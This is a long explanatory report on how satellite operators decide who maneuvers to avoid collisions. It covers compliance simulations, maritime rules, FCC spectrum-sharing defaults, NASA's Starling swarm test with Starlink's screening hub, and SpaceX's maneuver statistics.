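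In the simulation, the satellite with the higher catalog number moved. Guowang had the highest numbers and made more than half of all maneuvers, including those for its 746 conjunctions with Kuiper. If Kuiper's numbers had been higher, it would have made those 746 maneuvers instead. In the other study, the same researchers broke ties the opposite way, with the lower number moving. Both rules are reasonable, since one favors older satellites and the other newer ones, but if two operators chose different rules, either both satellites would move or neither would.

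More satellites may soon fall into the category that the coalition's rule leaves open. D'Amico et al., in *Space Safety and Sustainability, Part II*, recommend that the United States invest in AI that plans maneuvers autonomously.

### What happens when some operators don't comply

Borowitz and colleagues estimated the danger from operators that ignore a rule by adding up the collision probabilities of all conjunctions in which neither satellite moved. For example, 10,000 such conjunctions, each with a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, would give one expected collision.

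They first assumed that Guowang never maneuvered, while everyone else followed the maneuverability rule. The expected number of collisions was only 0.018 in the month, or about one every five years, because the other satellite almost always moved instead. Most of that risk came from a single conjunction, so the figure could easily differ in another month. Starlink, Kuiper and satellites outside the large constellations took over most of the maneuvers that Guowang didn't make.

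The researchers then assumed that only US operators complied, as might happen if the United States alone made the rule compulsory. Neither satellite moved in 219 conjunctions that month, which corresponds to one or two collisions a year. This is worse than the case with Guowang, because two foreign satellites could approach each other without either moving.

Finally, they had satellites ignore the rule at random:

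| Share of required maneuvers that satellites made | Collisions per year, more maneuverable satellite moves | Collisions per year, geometric rule or equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | About 0.3 | 4 to 5 |
| 50% | About 0.55 | 8 to 11 |

These collisions would come on top of those with small debris, which the catalog mostly left out.

Much of the maneuverability rule's large safety advantage in the simulations comes from the researchers' assumptions. Under that rule, if the responsible satellite didn't move, the other always did when it could. Under the geometric rule and the equal split, if one satellite failed to cooperate, neither moved. The researchers could have let the willing satellite make the whole maneuver under those rules too. If the backup satellite under the maneuverability rule also failed to move half of the time, about a quarter of conjunctions would end with neither satellite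 moving, compared with half under the other rules. The maneuverability rule would then have about half as many collisions as the others, instead of about one-fifteenth to one-twentieth as many.

The simulations also can't show whether operators would obey the rules, because the researchers set the level of compliance. Random lapses are a reasonable model of lost messages and human error, but an operator may also break a rule because it benefits from doing so. If everyone else moves whenever Guowang doesn't, Guowang saves fuel at almost no additional risk, so a reliable backup that prevents collisions also rewards operators for leaving the maneuvers to others.

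Voluntary rules also work only if operators accept them. The organizations that endorsed the coalition's document include Iridium, Planet and SES, but the 2024 version doesn't list SpaceX, Amazon or OneWeb. A report on a 2023 industry discussion by AMOS (2023), an annual conference on tracking objects in space, describes the practices as "aspirational."

### What satellites can learn from ships

Ships have had worldwide rules for avoiding collisions since 1972. By 2023, 164 states had joined the agreement, and their ships made up almost 99% of the world's merchant tonnage. Like satellites in orbit, ships on the open ocean are outside any country's territory, and their crews have to work out for themselves which ship gives way. Dickey examines which of the rules could also work in orbit.

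The maritime ranking by maneuverability transfers well to satellites. Ships with engines give way to sailing ships, sailing ships to fishing boats, and all of them to ships that can't steer. A captain only has to recognize the type of ship, not calculate how quickly it can turn. Fishing boats have priority partly because of what they are doing, and a satellite in its working orbit could have priority over one in transit for a similar reason.

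The maritime rules also don't set a single safe distance. Crews judge the risk from visibility, nearby hazards and how well the ships can maneuver. Satellite operators likewise have to consider how good the tracking data are, and a fixed minimum distance would be of little use to them. Two satellites on the same orbit may stay close for months without danger, while two on opposite sides of Earth may be minutes from colliding.

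Other rules fail because a satellite can't slow down or stop to gain time, as a ship can. Its speed depends on its orbit, so slowing down changes its path. Its operator has to decide before the commitment point, even if the operator still doesn't know what the other one will do.

A ship's crew can also see another ship turn, and ships use whistles and lights to signal their next move. Satellite operators mostly rely on email and telephone. If nobody answers, the caller may have outdated contact details, the other office may be closed, or its staff may be refusing to reply. Dickey suggests a shared contact list, deadlines for replying, and transponders on satellites. Transponders would broadcast a satellite's current position, but operators would still have to publish its planned maneuvers.

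These differences make it difficult to apply one of the most useful maritime rules, that a ship with the right of way must still act if the other ship doesn't do enough to avoid a collision. Dickey proposes that satellite operators do the same, perhaps by setting a deadline before the conjunction, when the satellite with the right of way would move if the other hadn't begun to.

That deadline can't be too late. By the approximation used earlier for a small push along the orbit, a satellite can shift its position by 25 kilometers, the distance used in the compliance study, with a push of about 5 centimeters per second if it has 48 hours, but it needs about 39 if it has only six. The originally responsible satellite would also have to stay on course after the deadline. Otherwise it might begin a late maneuver just as the other satellite took over.

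### Radio interference as a give-way problem

Constellations that use the same radio frequencies have to decide which one gives way when their satellites line up over the same ground antenna. Unlike a satellite in orbit, a transmitter can stop or switch to another frequency, and the interference ends once the satellites move apart.

The US Federal Communications Commission requires operators of satellites in non-geostationary orbits, which move across the sky as seen from the ground, to coordinate their use of shared frequencies in good faith. If they fail to agree, a default rule takes effect when interference raises the noise in a receiver by more than 6%, according to *Sharing among NGSO FSS space stations* in the January 2025 text of the Code of Federal Regulations. The affected stations of each system may then use only an equal part of the band, so two systems get half each, and three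 get a third each. The system whose first working satellite launched earliest chooses its part first. All the systems may use the whole band again once the interference drops below the limit.

A simple calculation shows how severe this default is. The maximum rate at which a radio link can carry data is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the band, S the strength of the signal and N the noise. Suppose the signal is normally ten times as strong as the noise. If the noise rises by 6%, the link loses about 2% of its capacity. If the operator has to give up half of the band, and signal and noise in the other half stay as they were, the link loses 50%. The noise would have to rise to more than four times its normal level before half of a quiet band could carry more data than the whole noisy one. This is a calculation for one link, not a simulation of two constellations, which could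 often avoid interference by using different satellites.

Both operators therefore have good reason to reach an agreement. But the default affects what they agree on, because neither will accept less than it would get without a deal. Suppose a large operator earns 100 with the whole band and 50 with half, while a small one earns 20 and 10. If they coordinate their satellites, each can earn 95% of what it would earn with the whole band, or 95 and 19. The large operator gains 45 from the agreement and the small one gains 9. If they divide the total gain of 54 equally, the large operator pays the small one 18. The small operator then has 37, more than the 20 it would earn with the whole band.

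An equal default gives a small system considerable bargaining power. It may also encourage operators to launch one satellite early to get the first choice of frequencies. But operators have a duty to negotiate in good faith, and interference is often brief, which should limit how much an operator can demand.

This equal split applies mainly to systems that the FCC considered in the same application round. The FCC's *Spectrum Sharing Rules for NGSO Fixed-Satellite Service Systems* (2024) sets out how systems from later rounds must show that they won't interfere too much with earlier ones. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, a later system may reduce an earlier system's long-term data throughput by no more than 3% and make the earlier system's links unavailable for no more than an additional 0.4% of the time. These limits apply to each new system's own analysis and don't measure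 how much throughput satellites lose in practice.

A newcomer therefore has to give way, much like a satellite passing through another operator's orbit, but only for a limited time. According to the FCC's *Spectrum Sharing Rules for NGSO Fixed-Satellite Service Systems; Correction* (2025), systems from a later round must protect earlier ones until ten years after the first approval in the later round. After that, all of them share the band under the default rule. The newcomer's bargaining position should improve as that date approaches, because it can more easily wait for the equal split.

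The FCC changed these rules in 2023 and 2024. The requirement to protect earlier systems had not yet taken effect when the FCC published the correction in January 2025, and some details may have changed again by late 2026.

### When satellites follow different rules

In each simulation by Borowitz and colleagues, every satellite followed the same rule or didn't move at all. Real operators could each follow a sensible rule and still fail to coordinate. Satellites A and B, the light one that people steer and the heavy automated one, show how:

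| A's operator follows | B's software follows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| More maneuverable satellite moves | Lighter satellite moves | Neither moves |
| Lighter satellite moves | More maneuverable satellite moves | Both move, possibly in the same direction |
| More maneuverable satellite moves | Equal split | Only B moves, and only half as far as necessary |

Simulations that only vary the level of compliance would miss these failures, because each operator would count as fully compliant with its own rule. The same failures can happen when two operators follow the same rule but use different data. While preparing their simulations, Borowitz and colleagues found that sources sometimes disagreed about a satellite's mass, owner type or country. If the lighter satellite is supposed to move and each operator believes the other's is lighter, each will wait for the other.

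The Space Safety Coalition asks operators to tell each other how they interpret the rules and what maneuvers they plan. It also asks operators of automated satellites to publish how their software works and have experts review it. Sharing this information makes mismatches between operators easier to find before a conjunction, but operators have to keep the descriptions up to date.

Operators can also make a separate agreement with each neighbor, as the AIAA document advises when frequent conjunctions are likely. This works for a few large constellations, but 20 operators that all encounter one another would need 190 agreements, and each operator's software would have to apply the right one. An operator could instead claim responsibility for each conjunction as it arises, an approach that NASA's Starling mission tested with Starlink.

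## Tests in orbit: the Starling swarm and its coordination with Starlink

NASA built Starling to find out whether several satellites with one owner can make decisions together in orbit. In a later phase, it also used them to test coordination with another operator. The four satellites, each about the size of two stacked cereal boxes, launched in July 2023 and flew at an altitude of about 575 kilometers. They made decisions using optimizers and planners written by engineers rather than learned policies.

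### Three satellites and one plan

In the experiment on distributed planning, the satellites studied the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged gas high in the atmosphere. The gas slows GPS signals by an amount that depends on their frequency, so a receiver that picks up two frequencies can estimate how many electrons lie along the signal's path. The researchers limited how many GPS satellites each Starling satellite could observe, so the swarm had to divide them up. Spreading observations widely works best when the gas varies little, but if there is a small, short-lived patch of dense gas, several satellites should observe it from different angles.

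Adams, Frank and colleagues, in *Advancing Autonomy in Distributed Space Systems*, describe how the software scored a plan. In simplified form, the score was

α × [β × E + (1 − β) × X] + (1 − α) × C

E rewards observing distant GPS satellites, X rewards signals that pass through dense gas, and C adds a fixed amount for every GPS satellite that at least one member of the swarm observes. The researchers balance these three terms by setting α and β, both between 0 and 1.

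Every second, each satellite sent its own rewards to the others, collected theirs, worked out the best plan for the whole swarm, and then followed its own part of that plan. This avoids the repeated bidding of an auction, because satellites with the same information and software reach the same plan. But any difference in their information can lead to different plans.

*Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results* (Miller, Adams and colleagues, 2024) analyzes about an hour and a half of this planning on 22 March 2024. Three satellites had identical plans in 893 of 2,709 one-second cycles, or 33%. When their plans differed, they agreed again after 2.04 seconds on average and 46 seconds at most. The project's goal was for them to agree again within five minutes.

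The average probably understates how long disagreements lasted. Dividing the 1,816 cycles of disagreement by the 892 steps from one agreeing cycle to the next gives 2.04, which suggests that the average includes a gap of zero whenever one agreeing second directly followed another. If agreement typically held for three seconds, a typical disagreement would have lasted about six seconds, still far below the goal.

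The table shows a disagreement that Adams and colleagues give as an example. Its numbers identify GPS satellites, and each row is the plan that one Starling satellite calculated for all three.

| Plan calculated by | For Starling-2 | For Starling-3 | For Starling-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-2 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 21 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| Starling-3 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 9, 14, 21, 22 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
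| Starling-4 | 16, 17, 27, 30 | 8, 9, 14, 21 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |

If each satellite followed its own part of its own plan, none of them observed GPS satellite 8, because Starling-3 and Starling-4 each left it to the other. One plan also included a GPS satellite that was out of view, but the software corrected that error a second later.

This is miscoordination between satellites that share a goal, an owner and a program. It did no harm because each satellite recorded all the GPS signals anyway, so that researchers could check the choices afterward. A swarm that divided up maneuvers this way would have to wait for agreement before firing any thrusters.

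Even when the satellites agreed, their plan covered every GPS satellite in view in only 689 of the 893 cycles. Some of the other cycles may have had more GPS satellites in view than the swarm was allowed to observe.

### The anomalies and the missed target

The experiment ran on three satellites because the fourth, Starling-1, had problems with its thrusters and its radio link to the ground. A propellant leak lowered its orbit and left it more than 3,000 kilometers from the others, out of range of the radios that linked the swarm. Controllers maneuvered the other three to close the gap, but the faulty ground link limited what they could upload to Starling-1, and it never received the planning software. The other satellites could in principle have passed the software on, but files larger than about 50 kilobytes often failed to arrive intact. The swarm's radio network otherwise met its targets,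 with a reliability well above 90%.

The experimenters also wanted to show that a swarm needs fewer commands from the ground. They planned to count the commands needed to change the swarm's behavior. Then NASA gave day-to-day control to the manufacturer, Blue Canyon Technologies, and dropped real-time contact with the satellites from the experiment, so the experimenters had to measure the size of the uploaded files instead. They missed their target for reducing commands because of software overhead, according to *Starling CubeSat Swarm*, a set of slides by Benz, the project manager of the extended mission.

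The satellites could change their observation plan every second, but people spent most of a week preparing each two-day run. In the preparations that Adams and colleagues describe, a satellite's command timeline could contain more than 300 commands, and a complete delivery could include 34 files per satellite. When a rehearsal required the team to shift the timelines by 15 minutes, rescheduling took so much work that they wrote a program to do it. A swarm in routine service might need less preparation, since much of this work came from testing new software on a mission shared with other experiments.

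The experiment with onboard maneuver planning did worse. The software was meant to keep the satellites in formation, with people on the ground approving each plan. Its first plan, in February 2024, called for a total speed change of 4.56 meters per second, when the limit was 0.6. One cause was an error in how the navigation software converted between coordinate systems. After engineers worked around this, the plans met the limits, but tests showed that the planning software would send its commands at the wrong times. The planning software never executed a maneuver during the primary mission, and people on the ground commanded every formation change.

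Miller and colleagues count three of the mission's five objectives as full successes and two as minimum successes. By the end of the primary mission in May 2024, Starling had shown that satellites could agree on what to observe, but not that they could maneuver by themselves, which the test with Starlink required.

### How two constellations can maneuver into each other

NASA first planned to fly Starling at 555 kilometers, among Starlink satellites. NASA's collision-risk group advised going 10 kilometers higher, according to SpaceNews. Starling ended up at the edge of Starlink's highest shell, a layer of satellites that orbit at nearly the same altitude as one another.

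Under the existing agreement, SpaceX makes all the avoidance maneuvers and NASA announces its own maneuvers a day ahead. This arrangement is poorly suited to a swarm meant to plan its own maneuvers at short notice.

Without that day's notice, two constellations can maneuver into each other because their plans change much more often than the Space Force screens them. Starlink's software recalculates about 48 times between one screening and the next. Suppose the midnight screening shows both operators that satellites from two such constellations will pass dangerously close at 18:00. At 02:00 the first satellite plans to climb, and ten minutes later the second plans to climb too. Both submit their new paths, but they burn at 07:00, before the next screening at 08:00. By then they may be on course to collide again. Each can plan another maneuver, but the following screening isn't until 16:00,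 two hours before the encounter.

Newman and Hejduk (2024), in *Automating Maneuvers*, write that some operators of large constellations originally thought their satellites could safely make decisions without near-real-time information from outside, but changed their minds as more constellations were launched. The remedy was therefore to exchange plans faster rather than to improve the software on each satellite.

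### A hub and a list of claims

NASA, SpaceX and their partners began designing a faster exchange in 2021. Every participating operator would send its satellites' ephemerides, including planned maneuvers, to a hub on the ground. The hub would screen each new ephemeris against the latest ones from all the other operators and report the results in less than a minute. Operators could instead send their plans directly to one another, but then each would have to repeat the same calculations.

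The one-minute limit matters most for satellites without a continuous link to the ground. According to Newman and Hejduk, such a satellite has to send down its plan, wait while its control center submits the ephemeris and gets the results, and then receive them, all during one pass over a ground station.

Hejduk and colleagues describe three ways to submit an ephemeris:

| Type | Meaning | What the hub does |
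|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The operator is only exploring this path | Sends the results to that operator alone |
| Candidate-definitive | The operator will fly this path if screening finds no conjunction above its risk limit | If the path passes, records it as the satellite's plan and informs the other operators affected. If not, tells only the operator that submitted it |
| Definitive | The operator intends to fly this path whatever the screening finds | Records the path and warns both operators of any serious conjunction |

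An operator can also submit several candidate-definitive paths in order of preference, and the hub accepts the first that passes. This suits satellites that can't stay in contact long enough for repeated attempts.

The hub also keeps a shared list of serious conjunctions. Each starts as unclaimed, meaning neither operator has committed to moving. An operator that claims a conjunction promises to submit a new path that resolves it without creating another serious one. The other operator should keep to its announced path until the encounter is over. If it changes course anyway, it may have to make an avoidance maneuver itself. A resolved conjunction stays on the list, and the hub marks it as needing action again if the risk rises.

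The third option is to refuse. A satellite may lack thrusters or have a fault, or the warning may come after its commitment point. Its operator may also consider the risk too small to act on, or may share ephemerides without taking part in avoidance. Any of these refusals is useful because the other operator then knows that it has to move.

In the earlier two-satellite game, a claim settles which satellite moves, as the coin toss did. B does best to hold course if A has claimed the conjunction and to move if A has refused it. An operator that wants to avoid maneuvering therefore has a reason to refuse first.

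Operators can also see from the list whether anyone has claimed a conjunction. If nobody has, an operator can move its own satellite in time, without waiting to hear from the other operator. Under a fixed right-of-way rule, an operator may know that the other satellite should move but not whether the other operator has seen the warning.

### Why the designers gave up on conflict-free paths

For some time, the designers expected everyone to use the candidate-definitive option. The hub would accept only paths without serious conjunctions, so its records would always be free of conflict. They dropped this approach for several reasons.

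Conflicts would still have appeared in the records. The hub has to accept the path of a satellite that can't maneuver, even if that path passes close to another satellite. Solar activity also changes the density of the upper atmosphere, which alters the drag on satellites and their predicted positions, so two paths that passed screening one day may conflict the next even though neither operator has planned a maneuver.

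When that happens, the next operator to submit a routine update fails the screening and has to move, which penalizes frequent updates. Suppose one operator updates every ten minutes and another every eight hours, and a change in the atmosphere brings two of their satellites' paths together at a random moment. The first operator will be the next to submit about 99% of the time, so it will make nearly all the maneuvers even though it supplies the better data.

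An operator could exploit this by updating less often, which would also leave its neighbors with older information. Hejduk and colleagues considered requiring updates at regular intervals, but then small differences in timing would decide who moves. If both operators had to submit every hour, one could always submit a minute after the other. After a change in the atmosphere, the other operator's update would come first in 59 cases out of 60, and that operator would have to move.

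The best choice of which satellite should move depends on the geometry of the encounter and on what each operator needs its satellite to do. A first-come, first-served rule is transparent and looks fair, but the order of submission reflects neither of these factors.

The hub could instead apply detailed rules about who should move. It would then need information that operators may regard as proprietary, and every operator would have to accept its decisions. It would also have to account for private agreements, such as those between SpaceX and OneWeb on OneWeb satellites that pass through Starlink's shells on their way up or down. During busy periods, operators may assign responsibility for maneuvers in daily meetings, and these changes would be hard to track in a central program.

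### Audit instead of command

The designers therefore let operators decide who moves and use the hub to record what the operators did. Each operator's licensing authority can examine the record and act if the operator broke its license terms. The authority doesn't need to care which satellite moved, as long as one did when necessary and both operators accept how they shared the work. An operator that thinks another is shirking can move its own satellite and complain later.

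Newman and Hejduk doubt that a central authority was possible. The European Union, Australia, Japan and India are building their own centers for space safety, and each will probably have its own rules. Getting Russia and China to accept the same rules would be harder still. A central authority also could not have forced operators to follow its orders. The record, by contrast, was meant to be open for anyone to inspect.

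Voluntary claims also work better than orders when communications fail. If a satellite's ground station is down, an order may never reach the satellite, while the authority that sent it assumes it was obeyed. With voluntary claims, the other operator can see that the conjunction is unclaimed and act.

But an audit comes too late to prevent a collision, and its effect depends on the authority that carries it out. A government may be lenient with a company whose satellites it relies on. The record also doesn't show whether a stated reason for refusing was true, since a false claim of thruster trouble looks the same as a true one unless someone investigates.

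### The advantage of waiting

Hejduk and colleagues concede that the list doesn't stop an operator with a later commitment point from waiting. In their example, one operator must commit 24 hours before the encounter and the other 12 hours before, so the second can leave the conjunction unclaimed until the first runs out of time. The second operator never has to refuse, and on any one day its delay looks the same as a sensible wait for better tracking data.

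The second operator can shift the work of maneuvering to the first most easily when the conjunction is most dangerous. Suppose the first operator regards a collision as 10,000 times as bad as a maneuver, which is what the usual maneuver threshold, a collision probability of 1 in 10,000, implies. If the probability of collision is 1 in 1,000 and the other satellite holds course, doing nothing is on average as bad as ten maneuvers. The first operator should therefore rely on the second only if it is more than 90% sure that the second will move. At a collision probability of 1 in 5,000, that figure drops to 50%.

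The first operator can reverse the situation by letting its own deadline pass. It can then no longer move safely, so the second operator has to move or accept the whole risk. Logging a refusal at that point would make this clear. Which operator gives in would then depend on how much risk each is willing to bear, which a coordination system should avoid.

SpaceX has a partial remedy for satellites that pass through its shells, which it calls "time-domain deconfliction" in a report to the Federal Communications Commission. The passing satellite is responsible for maneuvering well before the encounter, and SpaceX is responsible closer to the time. If the passing satellite doesn't move, or doesn't move far enough, SpaceX's satellite still can. This settles in advance who should act first and makes SpaceX's later commitment point a backup, but the passing satellite still does most of the maneuvering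 when everything goes as planned.

Neither the audit nor this arrangement defines a fair share, which is left to the licensing authorities' guidance. An auditor would have to look at many conjunctions together, because an operator's bad-faith waiting can be detected only from a pattern in which the other side always ends up claiming the conjunction.

### What NASA and SpaceX flew

*Starling Swarm Technology Mission Status and Extended Mission* (Cannon, 2023), presented three weeks after launch, describes a plan for a nine-month trial. Starling's satellites would find conjunctions themselves, plan maneuvers and carry them out after the hub had screened them. The operators would share claims through the hub instead of negotiating by phone or email.

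Most of Starling's conjunctions with Starlink were too harmless to require action. The planners therefore intended to set the threshold far below the usual one, so that harmless encounters would trigger the system. They could also lower Starling's orbit to get more such encounters. People would monitor the system, stop it if necessary, and handle any serious conjunction by hand. These precautions made the trial safe, but they meant it would not test the system on a conjunction that required action.

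NASA had scheduled the trial for January to September 2024. Problems with one Starling satellite, whose software rebooted often, moved the planned dates to 20 May through 31 December. Newman and Hejduk list three targets: results from the hub in less than a minute, onboard detection of nearly all serious conjunctions, and a planned maneuver for nearly all of those. They consider "nearly all" sufficient because a conjunction usually appears several days ahead and the software gets repeated chances to catch it.

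In March 2025 NASA announced that the test had succeeded. Starling had used the screening service to accept responsibility for a close approach with a Starlink satellite, then planned and executed a maneuver that resolved it. SpaceX normally moves its satellite instead. This was also progress for Starling, whose onboard software had not completed any maneuvers during its primary mission.

NASA gives a more cautious account of the encounter in a later mission summary, revised on 19 March 2026, writing that the maneuver resolved "a conjunction simulation test" with a Starlink satellite. This fits the plan to use harmless encounters. The maneuver was real, but the satellites were probably in no danger of colliding.

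| | 2023 plan | What NASA reported | SpaceX's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Nine months from January 2024 | Test completed by March 2025 | Continuing |
| Hub | Built by NASA from its drone-traffic software | Designed with NASA, implemented by SpaceX | Run by SpaceX |
| Maneuver responsibility | Either operator can claim it | Starling claimed it | Either operator can accept it |
| Types of ephemeris | Three | Not stated | Two |
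| Evidence | Many conjunctions over the whole period | One maneuver described | Routine use by several operators |

The change of hub is the largest departure from the plan. By 2023, NASA's Ames Research Center had built and tested a hub called Freddie, based on its system for keeping drones apart, but in 2024 Newman and Hejduk described the trial's hub as SpaceX's work and expected the company to keep running it afterward.

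Starlink now offers the resulting service free of charge and typically returns results in under a minute. Starlink's *Quick Start* describes two types of submission, which match two of the original three. A "definitive" trajectory is a satellite's planned path, while a "hypothetical" one lets the operator test a path without replacing its current plan. An operator can test a path for conflicts before submitting it as definitive, though another operator may change its plan in between. Starlink shows definitive trajectories and the conjunctions they cause to all users, but shows hypothetical ones only to the operator that submitted them.

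More than a dozen operators took part in a closed trial of the platform, according to Starlink. SpaceX opened it more widely on 25 August 2026 as part of its Stargaze service (donmcgee, 2026, *SpaceX Expands ‘Stargaze’ Free Space Safety Service for Commercial Satellite Operators*). SpaceX has also joined the government's TraCSS system as its tenth trial user, which lets the system test on-demand screening of maneuvers at a significant scale, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *TraCSS Welcomes SpaceX as 10th Beta User*.

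The designers had promised to publish the full results of the Starling trial. The *Schedule* (2025) of the Small Satellite Conference lists a talk on it by Hendriks, Hejduk and colleagues on 11 August 2025, but no full results paper seems to have followed by October 2026. In its announcement, NASA didn't say how many conjunctions the system handled or missed, how often people stepped in, or whether it met the three targets. One success would be unsurprising even from a system that failed half the time.

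NASA has since used Starling for other experiments. In one account, NASA reports that the satellites switched on their own radios to learn from one another about changes in the ionosphere, and that they tested new software for planning maneuvers. In another, NASA describes a test in which a satellite worked out its orbit by observing other objects in space. NASA doesn't mention a second test with another operator in either account.

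### Rivals and larger groups

Starling's operators and SpaceX cooperated under unusually favorable conditions. They had worked together on the system's design, and NASA doesn't compete with SpaceX for internet customers. Moving was also only a small burden on Starling, because its mission was to test maneuvers. In terms of the earlier game, Starling's operators may have preferred to be the side that moved, so the two sides had almost nothing to bargain over. The test shows that an operator can claim a conjunction through the hub and then maneuver as promised, but not that it will do so when the maneuver interrupts paid work.

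A competitor of SpaceX would also have to send its plans to a hub that SpaceX runs. All users can see definitive trajectories, so SpaceX learns little from them that others don't. Hypothetical trajectories could reveal more about what an operator is considering. Other users can't see these, but SpaceX controls the system that stores them. Newman and Hejduk imagined a hub in a neutral country, and suggested that the US Department of Commerce might eventually take over SpaceX's hub. A neutral hub might make rivals more willing to take part.

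If several hubs operate side by side, they need to share claims as well as ephemerides. Otherwise one operator could claim a conjunction on one hub while the other operator, using a different hub, sees it as unclaimed and moves its satellite too.

With many constellations, promises can conflict. Suppose B has claimed a conjunction with A, so A should stay on course. A then receives a warning about a piece of debris and has to maneuver because the debris can't. A's new path may undo B's avoidance maneuver, and B's next correction may bring it close to a satellite of C. The hub would reveal each new conflict within a minute, but it can't guarantee that the corrections will stop causing new conflicts before an operator reaches a commitment point. A test with one Starling satellite and one Starlink satellite can't show how often that would happen.

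Simulations could help researchers study crowded orbits, but testing how rivals behave requires operators who have strong reasons to avoid maneuvering and who commit to their decisions at different times. SpaceX's service may already be producing such cases. To learn from them, researchers would need the record of which operators claimed a maneuver, which refused and which waited. Newman and Hejduk wanted to make that record public.

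## What operators' maneuver records show

Few operators publish how often their satellites move out of the way. SpaceX reports to the Federal Communications Commission every six months, a commitment it made when the commission approved its plans for Starlink. In its report of 1 July 2026, SpaceX (2026) counted the avoidance maneuvers from December 2025 through May 2026:

| | First generation | Second generation |
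|---|---|---|
| Avoidance maneuvers | 65,137 | 142,015 |
| Yearly rate per satellite | about 36 | about 46 |

The total is 207,152 maneuvers, or one every 76 seconds on average. According to a 2023 description by Starlink's engineers, fixed rules and a planner choose these maneuvers, so the record concerns engineered automation rather than learned behavior. SpaceX doesn't say how the other satellites in these conjunctions make their decisions.

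A Starlink satellite moves when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, while the common threshold is 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also has its satellites move for some close approaches based on predicted distance alone.

SpaceX has an interest in how these figures look. It has applied to expand Starlink to 100,000 satellites, and in the same report it urges the commission to make other operators publish the same information. An independent calculation suggests that the count is at least plausible. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, used public orbital data to estimate how often another object would pass within 1 kilometer of a Starlink satellite if nobody maneuvered. Their formula gives once every 47 seconds, and their simulation gives about once every 66 seconds. In the six months from June 2025, SpaceX reported one maneuver every 1.8 minutes. The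 comparison is loose because SpaceX doesn't use a distance of 1 kilometer to decide when to maneuver.

Starlink's six-month count of collision-avoidance maneuvers quadrupled in eighteen months. Advanced Television's *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (2025) gives 50,666 maneuvers for the six months to November 2024 and 144,404 for the next six. The following two six-month counts were 148,696 and 207,152. Growth in the number of satellites doesn't explain the whole increase, since Starlink grew from about 6,000 in 2024 to more than 10,000 in June 2026, according to Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026). SpaceX has also tightened its threshold for maneuvering over the years, which raises the count, while better tracking can lower it. In *Starlink close encounters decrease despite ever-growing number of satellites*, Hugh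 Lewis, a professor of astronautics, gave better tracking as one possible reason for an earlier dip. The number of maneuvers is therefore a poor measure of how crowded the orbits are.

A maneuver doesn't remove all of the risk. Lewis told Pultarova that each one leaves a collision probability of about 1 in a million, so a million maneuvers would leave about one expected collision. He expects Starlink to pass a million maneuvers in total as early as June 2027. His figure seems high, since a remaining risk above 3 in 10 million should trigger another maneuver. If each maneuver left a risk just under that threshold, the roughly 356,000 maneuvers in the year to May 2026 would add up to 0.11 expected collisions, or one in about nine years at that rate. Conjunctions that never reach the threshold add to this risk, and SpaceX doesn't report how many there are.

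### Why other satellites rarely move for Starlink

Outside standing agreements, other satellites moved to avoid Starlink satellites fewer than 20 times in those six months. Starlink satellites moved 1,809 times to avoid a single neighbor, Tiantie Keji, which belongs to the Chinese operators GUOX and ZJ Lab.

Other operators were probably not free-riding on most of Starlink's maneuvers. An operator free-rides only if it would have had reason to move had Starlink stayed put, and SpaceX moves its satellites at a lower threshold than the common one of 1 in 10,000. In the traffic simulation by Borowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 raised the number of maneuvers about 7.6 times. If the number kept rising at that rate down to SpaceX's threshold, only about 1,300 of the 207,152 Starlink maneuvers, or 1 in 160, would have been necessary under the common threshold.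 This extrapolation is crude, partly because the simulation left out debris, but it suggests that other operators usually had no reason to move.

Even 1,300 is far more than 20. Some of those maneuvers would have been to avoid debris and dead satellites, which can't maneuver, but SpaceX doesn't say what share. The ten objects that Starlink avoided most often are all satellites and account for 13,541 maneuvers, but the list doesn't show which of them have working thrusters.

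SpaceX's practice explains more of the gap. It coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the half-year and in most cases moved its own satellite. Benz told NASA that SpaceX usually takes responsibility for maneuvering when the other operator shares its predicted path. An operator that knows this should hold course, as in the two-satellite game when the other side always moves.

Fleet size also matters, because splitting maneuvers equally between operators would burden their satellites very unequally. For Tiantie Keji, 1,809 maneuvers in six months is about ten a day. If it had made half of them, it would have maneuvered about five times a day, leaving little time for anything else. Spread over more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, the maneuvers come to about one per satellite every three years. SpaceX also has the most to lose from debris at its own altitudes, which gives it reason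 to spend on safety even if nobody else does.

None of this rules out free-riding. Starlink maneuvers so early and at such low risk that the other operator seldom has to decide whether to move, so the totals can't show what it would have done. Only conjunctions whose risk exceeded both operators' thresholds could show that.

### Dividing the duty by time

For satellites that pass through its shells, SpaceX uses time-domain deconfliction, in which the passing satellite acts first and Starlink is the backup. For example, the operators might set the handover at 24 hours before the encounter. Until then, the passing satellite's operator can fit the avoidance maneuver into the climb or descent. At the handover, Starlink's software checks the latest prediction, and the Starlink satellite moves if the risk is still too high.

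Under this arrangement, a dangerous conjunction goes unresolved only if both the passing satellite and Starlink fail to deal with it. If the passing satellite fails in 5% of cases and Starlink in 1%, both fail in only 0.05%, provided the causes are unrelated. The satellites also act in turn, so they are less likely to steer into each other than if both reacted to the same warning. Once the operators have agreed on the handover, they don't have to contact each other about every conjunction.

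However, the causes are sometimes related. If the passing satellite's ephemeris is wrong, its operator may see no need to move, and Starlink's software, using the same file, may also calculate that no maneuver is needed. An unannounced maneuver after the handover would also make the arrangement fail.

Dividing the duty this way makes the statistics harder to interpret. When a passing satellite moves early, the Starlink satellite doesn't need to, and SpaceX acknowledges that it can't count such maneuvers accurately. The figure of fewer than 20 excludes them, so it understates how often other satellites moved for Starlink.

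### Missing, late and wrong information

The case that operators free-ride is stronger for data sharing, since publishing an ephemeris costs much less than maneuvering. Starlink encountered about 650 other maneuvering satellites in 2026, and only about half of their operators shared flight paths, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026).

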